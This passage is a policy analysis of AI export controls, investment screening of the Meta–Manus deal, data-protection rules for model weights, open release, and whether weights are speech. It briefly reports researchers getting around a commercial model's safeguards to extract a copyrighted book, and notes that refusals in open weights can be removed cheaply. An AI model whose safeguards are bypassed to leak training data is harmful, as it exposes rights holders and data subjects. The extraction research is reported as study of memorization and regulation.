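Butterfly Effect, a Chinese company founded in 2022, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In March 2025 it launched Manus, an agent that browses the web and writes reports for its users. That summer it rebranded Manus as a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Manus relied heavily on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude and versions of Alibaba's Qwen, so a control on the weights of leading models would not have covered most of what made it valuable.

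Manus's move to Singapore troubled American officials first. The American venture firm Benchmark Capital had invested in Manus, and Rhodium Group writes that Treasury struggled to justify reviewing the stake after the move. Treasury's October proposal would widen the definition of "principal place of business" to include the place where a company mainly operates, and would cover companies that a Chinese person can direct by contract or other means. Rhodium thinks Treasury probably wants to prevent a repeat of the Manus case.

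Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025 for more than $2 billion, and the Chinese authorities opened an investigation soon afterwards. On 27 April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to cancel it. Agentic Phenomenology's *China AI* (2026), a news digest that takes its account second-hand from a TechNode report, says the commission cited rules on foreign investment, technology exports and data exports, which cover different acts.

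The investment rules fit the order best, because they let the government prohibit a purchase. But they are difficult to apply here because Meta had bought a company in Singapore. According to the digest, the commission found that Manus had not finished separating from two affiliates in Beijing. On that view, Meta had also indirectly bought into Chinese companies.

The technology-export ground points to the company's transfer of technology to Singapore, months before Meta's purchase. If the engineers developed the core technology in China, the company may have needed a licence for that transfer. China's ministries did not propose to list agents by name until October 2026, so in April the commission would have had to rely on an older entry in the technology catalogue. The digest mentions restricted "core AI algorithms" but does not identify the entry.

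The data ground concerns the large amount of user information that Manus handles. Chinese law requires companies, whoever owns them, to undergo a security assessment before sending certain data abroad. Breaching this requirement would be a reason to stop the transfers or penalise the company, but not an obvious reason to cancel a sale.

The companies' next steps fit the investment ground. Lee (2026) reported in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* that Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by June. On 11 August Manus announced that it would become independent again and would delete data that certain users had created since 29 December. It attributed the deletion to "regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world", without naming them. Meta bought Manus on 29 December, so the deletion looks more like part of separating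 the two companies than a remedy for sending data out of China.

Meta maintained that the deal "complied fully with applicable law", as quoted in *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). According to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026), the founders were back in control by September, but ownership was still unsettled, and there was talk of the Chinese internet company Tencent becoming the largest shareholder.

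Meta had owned Manus for almost four months when China ordered it to return the shares, and the order could not remove the knowledge Meta's engineers had already gained. It did prevent Meta from directing what the Manus team would build next, which may matter more than the code the team had already written because the field moves quickly.

### Buying a team, or getting one without a purchase

Manus shows what an investment law can cover that an item list cannot. The engineers were worth more as a team than individually, and no control-list entry describes a team that works well together. The buyer also gets the right to decide which projects continue, who may use the product and whether to publish the next model. An American fund that takes a one-third stake in a Chinese laboratory may receive no weights or code, but its money can pay for the chips and salaries needed to build a future model.

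The same focus on ownership leaves out other ways to obtain a company's staff and technology. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the American AI company Inflection, including two of its founders, and paid a reported $650 million, mainly to license its models. It did not buy the company. Competition authorities can sometimes treat such an arrangement as a merger, but an investment rule that depends on acquiring shares may not apply. After China's order, a foreign company could still have tried to recruit Manus's engineers one by one. China's travel restrictions would hinder that only for people still within its reach.

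Licensing is another gap in the investment rule. Treasury's proposal does not cover deals in which Western drug companies license medicines from Chinese ones, according to Liu (2026), *Treasury sweeps biotech into proposed COINS Act restrictions*. A similar licence for an AI model could bring a Chinese developer as much money as selling shares. The rule would also not ordinarily cover an American company that pays a Chinese developer for API access, even though the payments help fund the developer's next model.

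British law goes further by letting ministers call in purchases of assets as well as companies, and its examples of assets include source code, algorithms and trade secrets. In July 2022 ministers blocked a licence that would have let a Beijing company use vision-sensing technology from the University of Manchester, although the deal included no stake in the university. Buyers don't have to notify the government of asset deals like this one.

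Even Britain's investment screening power applies only when one party acquires something from another on terms that a minister can forbid. But a company that downloads a published model gets the weights without negotiating with the developer, who may never learn the company's name.

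## Data rules and whether a model carries its training data

A government can allow a company to publish a model's weights and still forbid it to send patients' records abroad. If the model was trained on those records, the ban might cover the model too. Under American and European rules, whether it does depends mainly on whether anyone could get the data back out of the model. Under China's draft catalogue, it depends on which data the model was trained on, even if nobody could recover them.

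### How much of the data stays in the weights

A large model's weights are far too small to hold a copy of all its training data. In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained small language models on random strings of bits. Random strings contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by storing them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 3.6 gigabytes, which is less than 0.01% of a training set of 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 60,000 gigabytes of text.

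But a list of 100,000 names and telephone numbers takes up only about 5 megabytes. The weights could easily hold such a list, so their size is weak evidence of whether they contain the part of the data that a law protects.

What a model memorizes depends heavily on how often a text is repeated in its training data. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, gave open models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that each model would continue with exactly the 50 tokens that come next. For Llama 3.1 70B, released by Meta in 2024, that probability was above one half for about 42% of the first Harry Potter book. This threshold is demanding, since the model has to give each correct token a probability of almost 99% on average. The same model had memorized very little of most other books.

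Closed models can leak training data in the same way. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave four commercial models the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. After getting around Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards, they recovered 95.8% of the same Harry Potter book almost word for word. They recovered only 4% from GPT-4.1, which refused to continue.

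These results probably overstate how easily someone could extract a patient's record from a general chatbot, because famous books appear many times on the internet while a patient's record may appear only once in a training set. They are a better guide to a specialised model that a hospital has trained repeatedly on the same few thousand records.

### The American rule on bulk personal data

The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) created Part 202 of title 28 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The rule took effect on 8 April 2025 and restricts access to such data by six "countries of concern", which CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule* lists as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba. It also restricts access by "covered persons", such as companies with at least half their ownership in those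 countries and most people who live there.

The controlled item is a quantity of data about Americans. The department set lower thresholds for data it considers more sensitive:

| Type of data | "Bulk" means data on more than |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other large-scale biological data, such as a person's proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as faces and fingerprints | 1,000 people |
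| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health | 10,000 people |
| Finances | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a device number | 100,000 people |

Companies must add up their dealings with the same foreign party over the previous twelve months, so they cannot avoid a threshold by sending data in small batches. The thresholds still apply if companies remove names or encrypt the files. Certain data about the government, including precise locations at listed sensitive sites, are covered in any quantity.

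The rule applies to transactions that give a covered person access to the data. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the rule, it applies only if the transaction involves data brokerage or a vendor, employment or investment agreement. Data brokerage is prohibited, while the other three are allowed if the American party meets federal security requirements, unless they involve bulk genomic or similar biological data. An American hospital that meets those requirements could therefore hire a Chinese-owned firm to train a model on 50,000 patients' scans, but could not give the firm 150 patients' genomes.

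In the department's main example about a finished model, an American subsidiary of a company based in a country of concern trains a chatbot in the United States on bulk sensitive data about Americans. The chatbot can reproduce health data from its training when a user asks, though that isn't its main purpose. The subsidiary sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its own parent. L&E Global's *USA*, a guide for employers, uses the case to illustrate prohibited data brokerage, which includes selling data, leasing access to them or otherwise providing them in a commercial deal.

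The department accepts that licensing a chatbot does not necessarily give anyone access to its training data. In the example, the subsidiary breaks the rule because it knew or should have known that customers could use the chatbot to obtain that data. This reasoning would not apply to a chatbot trained on the same records but unable to reproduce them.

In a second example, an online gambling company trains an algorithm on bulk personal identifiers to find impulsive customers, and the algorithm can reveal those identifiers. The department treats it as evasion if the American subsidiary of, say, a Chinese company licenses the algorithm and passes it to its parent so that the parent can extract the identifiers.

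Neither example settles how much data a model must reveal before the rule applies. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on 50,000 patients' records and the developer's tests recover 40 of them. Training used bulk data, but the chatbot appears to give access to far fewer than 10,000 people's records, so the developer could argue that it is below the threshold. The department could answer that the tests found only what the testers knew how to find, and that a Chinese customer may try harder. The words "should have known" make it risky for a developer not to test at all.

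Handing over weights is riskier than selling chatbot subscriptions because the provider can no longer filter answers or block an account that sends thousands of suspicious questions. Someone with the weights can also remove the model's learned refusals and, like Cooper and colleagues, measure the probability of any passage directly. The chatbot example involves access over a network, but the definition of "access" in eCFR's *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* includes the ability to obtain or copy data in any form, which is broad enough to cover data recoverable from weights.

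Most general language models probably fall outside the rule because it excludes data lawfully available in widely distributed media. This exclusion covers most text on the open web, but not, for instance, a stolen database posted there. Data brokerage also has to be commercial. In another of the department's examples, an American scientist and a colleague in a country of concern exchange bulk genetic data for a joint paper, which doesn't count as data brokerage because no payment is involved. The rule therefore matters most to companies that sell models trained on private medical, financial or location data.

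### Personal data in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits transfers of personal data to countries outside the European Economic Area. If a model's weights contain personal data, a company in Paris that sends them to a customer in Singapore needs a legal basis for the transfer, such as approved contract terms. If the weights are anonymous, the GDPR does not limit the transfer.

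The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, addressed the question in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. The board rejected the view that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. To count as anonymous, a model has to pass two tests, taking into account all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use:

- The likelihood of extracting personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant.
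- The likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, deliberately or by accident, must also be insignificant.

The developer has to show this with evidence. Regulators may look at how it selected and cleaned the data, whether it used training methods that limit the influence of any one record, and how well the model resisted known attacks. Some models cannot pass, such as one fine-tuned on recordings of a person's voice to imitate it.

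Hamburg's data protection commissioner had reached the opposite conclusion in a July 2024 discussion paper, arguing that a language model stores no personal data. In the commissioner's view, training breaks text into tokens and turns them into numerical relationships, which no longer contain information about any particular person. The commissioner also argued that a correct statement about someone in the output does not prove that the model stored it, because the model may have produced it by chance, and that extraction attacks generally take disproportionate effort. On this view, people could still demand corrections to a chatbot's answers, but the GDPR would not cover the weights themselves.

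The description of tokens is accurate but only weakly supports the conclusion. A compressed photograph is also a set of numbers with no recognisable face in it until software decodes them. The experiments with books show that some models can reproduce passages too long for chance to be a plausible explanation. Hamburg's argument about effort is stronger, and it is compatible with the board's test, which allows a developer to show that extraction from a particular model is not a realistic possibility.

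The two positions also differ on what follows when a company trains a model unlawfully. In Hamburg's view, the developer's breach does not make another company's use of the model unlawful. The board agrees only if the model is truly anonymous. Otherwise, it expects the company using the model to have checked how the developer obtained the data.

The EU's Court of Justice has since made the definition of personal data depend more on who holds them. In September 2025, it held in *EDPS v SRB* that data with the names replaced by codes are not necessarily personal for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. By this reasoning, a model's weights might be personal data for the developer, which has the original records to compare them with, but anonymous for a customer who does not. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to write a similar approach into the GDPR.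 In February 2026, the board and the EU's data protection supervisor urged legislators to reject the change, which does not appear to have become law.

Courts applying copyright law have split on the closely related question of whether a model contains copies of its training data. In November 2025, a Munich court held in *GEMA v OpenAI* that OpenAI's models contained copies of nine German song lyrics, because simple prompts reproduced them largely intact. A week earlier, the High Court in London had held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy, because they did not store the photographs used in training.

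### Core data and important data in China

China's Data Security Law of 2021 classifies data by how much their misuse could harm the country. "Core data" concern national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. Regulations in force since January 2025 define "important data", the next level down, as data from particular fields, groups or regions, or of a certain precision and scale, that could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if leaked or misused. A company must pass a government security assessment before sending important data abroad.

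These definitions are too general for an engineer to apply, so some local authorities publish lists. The Beijing city government's *数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025 版）* (2025) gives examples of important data for the car industry. They include street images and traffic counts from around military zones, along with data that could reveal such sensitive information when combined and analysed. Movement data that reflect economic activity and certain information about charging networks are also on the list.

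The October 2026 draft of the technology catalogue would extend the core and important data classes to models. According to 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), the ministries would prohibit exports of large models that provide services after training on China's core data. They would restrict exports of models trained on important data, which would require a licence. The draft exempts traces of at most 0.1%.

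Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a state-media commentary account, explains in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* that both entries apply regardless of a model's size or number of parameters. They could therefore cover a model that falls far short of the draft's general tests for compute, size and rank. For example, a carmaker that trained a small driving model on footage from around a naval base might need a licence to send the model to a factory in Hungary, even if nobody could reconstruct any of the images from the weights.

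The origin test is stricter than the American and European tests, but there is a reason for this, since a model can learn something sensitive without memorizing any record. After training on detailed traffic data, for example, it might predict when supplies usually arrive at a base. The American chatbot example wouldn't cover that model, because the prediction discloses nobody's personal data. However, the origin test also misses some models. The data entries wouldn't cover a model trained only on ordinary data, even if its prediction were equally good.

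The ministry spokesperson's answer, as quoted in 华尔街见闻, applies the exemption for use over a network to "restricted" models but does not mention prohibited ones, such as those trained on core data. The principle behind the exemption would cover prohibited models too, since no technology leaves China. But if such a model repeated core data to a foreign user, the company might still have broken the rules on exporting data.

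### Checking what a model was trained on

A limit of 0.1% allows a lot of important data in a large training set. If officials count tokens, a developer that uses 15 trillion of them could include 15 billion tokens of important data, enough for 10 million records of 1,500 tokens each. A hospital that trains a small model on 1 billion tokens could include fewer than 700 such records. A company just above the limit could also get below it by adding ordinary text, without removing anything sensitive. The results would differ if officials counted documents or bytes instead, or if they counted a record again each time the developer repeats it in training.

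Officials cannot read this percentage off the weights. They could try membership inference, which compares how well the model predicts a passage with how well similar models not trained on that passage predict it. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports a version of this test strengthened by training many comparison models. In realistic conditions, the test still ranked a passage from the training set above one from outside it less than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Officials would also need the suspect data and enough computing power to train the comparison models.

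Extraction gives firmer proof when it works. If a model reproduces a confidential document that was never public, it was very likely trained on that document. But failing to extract a document doesn't show that it was absent from the training set, and extraction can't measure what share of the set it made up. Owners of sensitive data can make its use easier to detect by planting unique random phrases in their files and later testing whether a model assigns those phrases unusually high probability. This works only for data they marked in advance, and a careful developer may filter the phrases out.

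The most reliable evidence is in the developer's records. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that a developer keep its data, code and regular checkpoints, so that an inspector can repeat parts of the training run and compare the results. Finding restricted data this way would still be hard. If a run has 10,000 segments, 10 of them contain restricted data, and the inspector repeats 100 at random, the chance of picking at least one of the 10 is a little under 10%.

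For now, the system relies on self-assessment. When exporters register, the main details that China's Ministry of Commerce requires do not include the training data. DeepSeek and MiniMax both registered, then released models openly and licensed them abroad, according to Yuyuan Tantian. Chinese officials can demand records from companies in China and punish them for false ones. A foreign buyer cannot, and would mostly have to trust what the seller says about a model's origins.

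### Controlling dangerous biological data before training

Restricting the data before anyone trains a model on it avoids most of these problems. TechRepublic's July account of the Chinese plans mentioned limits on moving AI training data abroad, and some biosecurity researchers want a narrower control on data about pathogens. The American bulk-data rule does not provide that control, because it covers human biological data and expressly excludes any pathogen information mixed in with it.

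*Biological Data Governance in an Age of AI*, published in *Science* in February 2026, proposes five "Biosecurity Data Levels" modelled on laboratory safety levels. Most biological data would stay open. The strictest levels would apply to a small amount of new data linking changes in a dangerous virus to traits such as how easily it spreads or escapes immunity. Approved researchers could still use such data under supervision.

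The control here applies to a type of experimental result. To learn which genetic changes make a virus more dangerous, a model needs measurements as well as the virus's genetic sequence. Laboratories can produce these measurements by making thousands of variants and testing each one. The US National Academies concluded in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) that a shortage of such data was holding back AI models that might otherwise help design more harmful viruses.

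A dataset is also easier to supervise than a capability. A few laboratories produce these measurements and know what they have measured, and a funder can set conditions before the work starts. Nobody has to find out what a finished model can do or recover the data from its weights. Leaving dangerous data out of a model's training set, as the developers of the DNA model Evo 2 did with viruses that infect animals and plants, protects only that model. If the data are public, someone else can add them by fine-tuning.

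The proposal would hinder useful work, since vaccine designers need to know which mutations escape immunity. Researchers in poorer countries might also find it harder to get approval, although new outbreaks often begin there. The proposal's narrow scope partly answers this objection but also limits the protection. In September 2025, scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported using Evo models to design about 300 genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, 16 of which worked. The models learned from genetic sequences rather than tables of measured traits, and the sequences of most known viruses are already public.

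Some measurements are public too. In 2020 researchers published a table of the effects of nearly all 3,819 possible single changes to the part of the coronavirus that attaches to human cells. Governments and scientists used it to follow new variants during the pandemic. The table fits in an ordinary spreadsheet, and no data rule could now recover every copy.

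## What open release does to a control

Export-control law mostly exempts published information, which nobody can recall. American, Wassenaar and EU rules and China's draft catalogue all exclude information that is already public. A developer can therefore end the control on a model's weights by letting anyone download them. It is less clear whether the developer needs permission before doing so.

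### The publication exclusion

The American provision, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, covers unclassified technology and software made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting them on a public website is enough. The material is then outside the EAR, so BIS cannot require a licence to export it, even through an is-informed letter.

BIS has long read the words "has been made available" to cover the first upload, which therefore needs no licence. Under an official answer in *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, the EAR do not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question", so the scientist who asked could send a foreign journal a paper on a controlled subject. When BIS rewrote the definition in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), one commenter observed that a company could apparently free controlled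 technology from the rules by releasing it. Another called internet posting a "loophole", because the website might be obscure and the file might stay up only briefly. BIS confirmed that published technology is outside the EAR and left the rule as it was.

The exclusion also covers some transfers before publication. A developer may send material to foreign co-authors, reviewers or researchers doing fundamental research if it intends to make the material public once a journal or conference accepts it. The provision mentions datasets, algorithms and "some other representation of knowledge", which could well include weights.

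BIS described its wording as substantially the same as Wassenaar's. The general notes to the Wassenaar lists, which the EU repeats in its annex of dual-use items, lift the controls on technology and software "in the public domain". The notes don't settle whether first publication is itself an export that needs a licence, but at least one EU government has treated it as one. In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before publishing a paper on mutations that let bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. It granted the licence, but Fouchier's employer challenged the requirement. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, and an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds. If the EU ever listed model weights, a Dutch developer might need a licence to release them openly, while a US developer would not need one under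 the equivalent American rule.

China's draft would require a licence for later open releases of restricted AI technology, but the Ministry of Commerce's spokesperson promised that these licences would be automatic. The ministry excludes technology already made public through open-source release, academic papers or similar means. Beijing could still stop issuing the licences, so it would keep a power over open release that BIS has given up. The automatic licence presumably would not cover prohibited technology, such as an AI system for generating malicious code.

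### Restrictive licences and leaked weights

Many "open" models come with conditions, but only conditions on redistribution affect whether the weights are subject to the EAR. BIS stated in 2016 that copyright is not such a condition, and the same is true under Wassenaar's definition. A licence that lets approved researchers use the weights but forbids them to share copies would probably keep the weights subject to the EAR.

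It is less clear whether a model counts as published when its licence restricts use. Meta's licence for Llama 3 lets people redistribute the model, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission. Some newer Chinese licences also require large commercial users to negotiate, according to a November 2026 report from the House Homeland Security Committee. Such models still seem to count as published, since anyone can download the files and pass them on. Otherwise, a developer could keep its weights under export control by adding a commercial clause, even after a foreign military had downloaded them.

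An older version of the EAR, reproduced in COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations Handout from February 2001 Session* (2001), treated material as published if it was available to everyone free or for no more than the cost of copying and distributing it. The current provision sets no maximum price, so a company could in principle sell its weights and still have them count as published, provided that anyone could buy them and buyers could pass them on, though few companies would make money that way.

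A leak is harder to classify. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers under a non-commercial licence. About a week later someone posted them for anyone to download. A commenter had pointed out in 2016 that the American definition does not address information posted by someone other than its rightful owner. BIS agreed but said that other laws deal with such cases.

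Read literally, the American definition would let a thief end the export control on stolen weights by posting them, though the thief would still be liable for the theft. BIS could reply that the owner's restrictions on sharing still apply, because a thief has no right to lift them. That would keep the control formally in place, but anyone who sent a foreigner a copy of a file already available worldwide might then be breaking the law. The Chinese wording is loose enough that a leak could count as one of the "similar means" by which technology becomes public. Wassenaar's definition, like the American one, doesn't mention who made the material available.

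BIS has made two exceptions to the publication exclusion, one for encryption software and one for gun-making files posted online in a form ready for a 3D printer or machine tool. In 2013 people downloaded the plans for a printable pistol about 100,000 times in two days before the State Department had them taken down. The exception lets the government act against the person who posts such a file, but it doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. BIS could write a similar exception for weights, which are also files for a machine to use. An American developer would then need permission to release a listed model openly, and could challenge that requirement in court as a restriction on speech.

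### How published code weakened the encryption controls

The United States had a similar dispute over strong encryption, which the State Department treated as a munition until late 1996. In 1994 the department told an engineer, Philip Karn, that he could export a textbook containing encryption source code but needed a licence to export a floppy disk with the same code. In 1997 supporters of PGP, a program for encrypting e-mail, used this distinction to send its source code to Europe in printed books totalling more than 6,000 pages. Volunteers scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. The 2016 rule kept the distinction, so a printed book of encryption source code is outside the EAR but the electronic version is not.

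Printing would be much less useful for AI. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which would fill 56 million pages at 2,500 bytes a page.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, challenged the encryption controls in court after the State Department refused him permission to share an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper describing it (Rozenshtein, 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*). He won, and in 1999 an appeal court agreed that the source code was protected speech, because cryptographers use code to express ideas as mathematicians use equations. The court then withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel of judges could rehear the case, but the panel never ruled because the government gave way and let Bernstein post the work.

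The opinion therefore has no legal force, though other courts have followed its reasoning. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeal court held that encryption source code is protected. But a court can accept that code is speech and still restrict its publication. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeal court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against distributing it.

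The government relaxed the controls in January 2000. Under the licence exception reproduced by Casemine, people could export publicly available encryption source code to most destinations after notifying the government, even if the author charged royalties on commercial products developed from it. Since 2021, they have not had to notify the government if the code uses standard encryption methods.

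Encryption remains on the control list, and companies still have to classify many closed products, report on some and get licences for certain government customers. But these rules no longer keep strong encryption away from anyone who can download it. The court cases helped bring this about, and so did the sales American companies were losing to foreign products that encrypted data just as well.

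The encryption precedent is a good guide to how publication affects a control, but a weaker guide to whether governments should accept that effect. Encryption mainly protects the people who use it, and banks and shops needed it to do business online. A model that can attack other people's computers also has defensive uses, but governments have less reason to welcome its spread.

### Are weights speech?

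If BIS required a licence to publish weights, it would be deciding in advance who may publish, and American courts distrust that even more than punishment after publication. This objection to licensing depends on whether weights are speech.

Rozenshtein thinks model weights are generally not protected speech. The judges in Bernstein's case protected source code because people use it to explain ideas to one another. A programmer can quickly understand the code for a small AI model, but even an expert sees only a long list of numbers in the resulting weights. People distribute weights mainly so that computers can run them. Someone can learn about a model by studying its weights, but Rozenshtein borrows a reply from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, that a padlock isn't speech even though you can learn how it works by taking it apart.

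Rozenshtein allows for exceptions. A restriction on weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model, just as a ban on selling a video game would violate players' rights. But most people use models over a network and don't need the weights. The First Amendment would also apply if someone released weights to protest AI regulation, but the government could still win if it had an important reason unrelated to suppressing speech and restricted no more speech than necessary. With Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, Rozenshtein added in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* that no human writes a model's weights either, so they are almost never anyone's expression.

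Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, replies that weights are data rather than instructions, and that they represent a body of human speech that the model's developers chose and arranged. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated compiling other people's speech as expressive, even when a company does it with algorithms. Paradis points out that a model trained only on transcripts from Fox News would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC. He also argues that it doesn't matter that the weights are unreadable, because nobody can read the marks on a CD without a player either.

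On this view, a law aimed at language models must pass strict scrutiny, which means the government needs a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule. Paradis limits the argument to language models and would treat a protein-folding model like other scientific data.

The comparison with a CD is weaker than it looks, because a CD player reproduces the recording that the musicians made, while a language model can argue both sides of a question and write attack code that its developer never saw. But Rozenshtein's account doesn't fit everyone who receives weights. Researchers who study how models work internally do examine weights to learn from them, much as Bernstein's colleagues read source code. A rule that stopped two such researchers from exchanging weights would be closer to the old encryption controls than a rule that stopped a company from releasing a product would.

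How a law defines the models it controls could also affect whether it survives in court. Paradis accepts that some national-security laws have survived strict scrutiny. A control limited to models that tests show can help someone make a biological weapon would have a reasonable chance of surviving too. A control on every language model trained with more than 10^26 operations would be easier for exporters to apply but harder to defend as narrow, because many of the models it covered might be harmless.

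*Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) relies partly on the right to receive information, which lets Americans encounter ideas whatever their source. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to request delivery of communist propaganda mailed from abroad. Barthold is writing about what models produce, but the argument could also apply to a ban on downloading a Chinese model.

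No court appears to have decided whether model weights are speech. After the Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic, the AI policy writer Dean Ball urged lawyers to look for the best facts for such a case. Ball, quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, thought they would need a better argument than "code is speech".

### What remains of the control after release

Once a developer openly releases a file, an artifact control no longer applies to that file anywhere. If the developer later removes the file from its website, the control does not clearly return, because the developer has already made the file available, and copies remain in any case. The release does not change the status of the developer's unpublished files.

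If a law ties its threshold to the best open model, as ECCN 4E091 did, one company's release also loosens the control on its competitors.

A capability definition still describes a model after release, but officials may have nobody to enforce it against. If a law required a licence to supply any model that can find and exploit software flaws, public or not, people would still get copies of a released model from public websites and from one another. The developer could not check these users, or shut them out by switching the model off, which Anthropic was able to do with Fable 5. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, Nvidia's July 2026 industry letter supporting open models, concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". To work against open models, a capability definition has to apply before release, while the developer still holds the only copies.

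Rules on use have a similar weakness. An American who installs a published model for a Chinese military-intelligence unit still needs a licence, but the unit's own engineers can download and install the same model without American help.

Criminal law at least applies to the person who misuses the model. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. Public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee describe the attacker's tool as open-source Chinese security-testing software running on a DeepSeek model. Hacking a bank was already illegal, but the police could act only after the attack, and only if they found the attacker.

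### Governments and foreign open models

Export controls cover what leaves a country, so they give American officials almost no power over a Chinese model that an American company downloads. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, so exporters need a licence to send it American technology. The listing does not stop anyone in the United States from using Zhipu's open models. The House report cites a finding by the National Institute of Standards and Technology that Zhipu's newest model has the strongest cyber capabilities of any open model so far. It also warns that people can remove the safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

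The Commerce Department has a separate power over foreign technology in American supply chains, which it used in 2024 to ban the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software. It could try to ban Chinese models the same way. But that power rests on the sanctions statute, in which Congress protected "informational materials", and the developer of a published model could argue that its weights qualify.

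Governments can more easily restrict what they themselves use and buy. In early 2025 Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government systems. That April, the House Select Committee on China recommended stopping federal agencies and contractors from buying Chinese models, as reported in Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China’s DeepSeek AI Is a ‘Profound Threat’*. One of the committee's main complaints was that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China. This is a good reason to avoid DeepSeek's own app, but a company that runs the downloaded weights on its own servers does not have to send data to China.

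The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), produced with the Homeland Security Committee and released on 20 November, presents a seven-month study of why American companies use Chinese open models. The committees requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They found that the models are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading closed ones, and that no American open model matches them on both price and performance. They also found that the models may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss, and that China is deliberately using free distribution to make other countries dependent on its technology.

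The two chairmen compare these models to equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress eventually spent $5 billion to remove from American telephone networks. They expect models to be harder to remove. An engineer can find a radio on a tower, but a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without telling customers where it came from.

The report contains 12 recommendations. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the committees want to:

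- bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure
- create an "AI bill of materials", which would list the models inside a product
- set a standard for where models come from
- test Chinese models systematically
- start an American initiative to build open models

These are recommendations, not law. The proposed ban would have the advantage of applying to companies that officials can identify, and a contractor that lied about its models could lose its contract. The ban would still need to define a Chinese-developed model. An American company might take Chinese weights, train them further and sell the resulting model under its own name. Unless the law counts that model as Chinese, a contractor could avoid the ban by buying from such a company. But a law that covers every model derived from Chinese weights would require companies to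 trace a model's history through developers who may have kept no records. A bill of materials would help them do so when suppliers are honest.

The ban would address some of the committees' concerns better than others. Keeping Chinese models out of power stations and government offices would reduce dependence and limit the damage from hidden faults. It would do little about the hacking capabilities of Zhipu's models, because restrictions on federal contracts don't stop criminals from using them.

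In July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House and Congress were discussing proposals to ban or severely limit such models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI*. Most of Silicon Valley objected. A commentary from the think tank CNAS (2026) recommended gathering better evidence about the risks of Chinese models while acting directly against their developers, rather than banning the models or ignoring the risks.

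Congress has shown more interest in competing with Chinese models. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The House chairmen also want cheap American alternatives. Such models could well reduce dependence on China, but under the current EAR a Chinese military laboratory could download the published weights without a licence.

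## Distillation and the problem of the copied capability

A developer that keeps its weights private still sells the model's answers, and a competitor can train another model on those answers. In 2026 American companies and officials accused several Chinese laboratories of doing this on a very large scale. Congress considered a bill that would punish laboratories for the way they obtained the answers.

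### How one model learns from another

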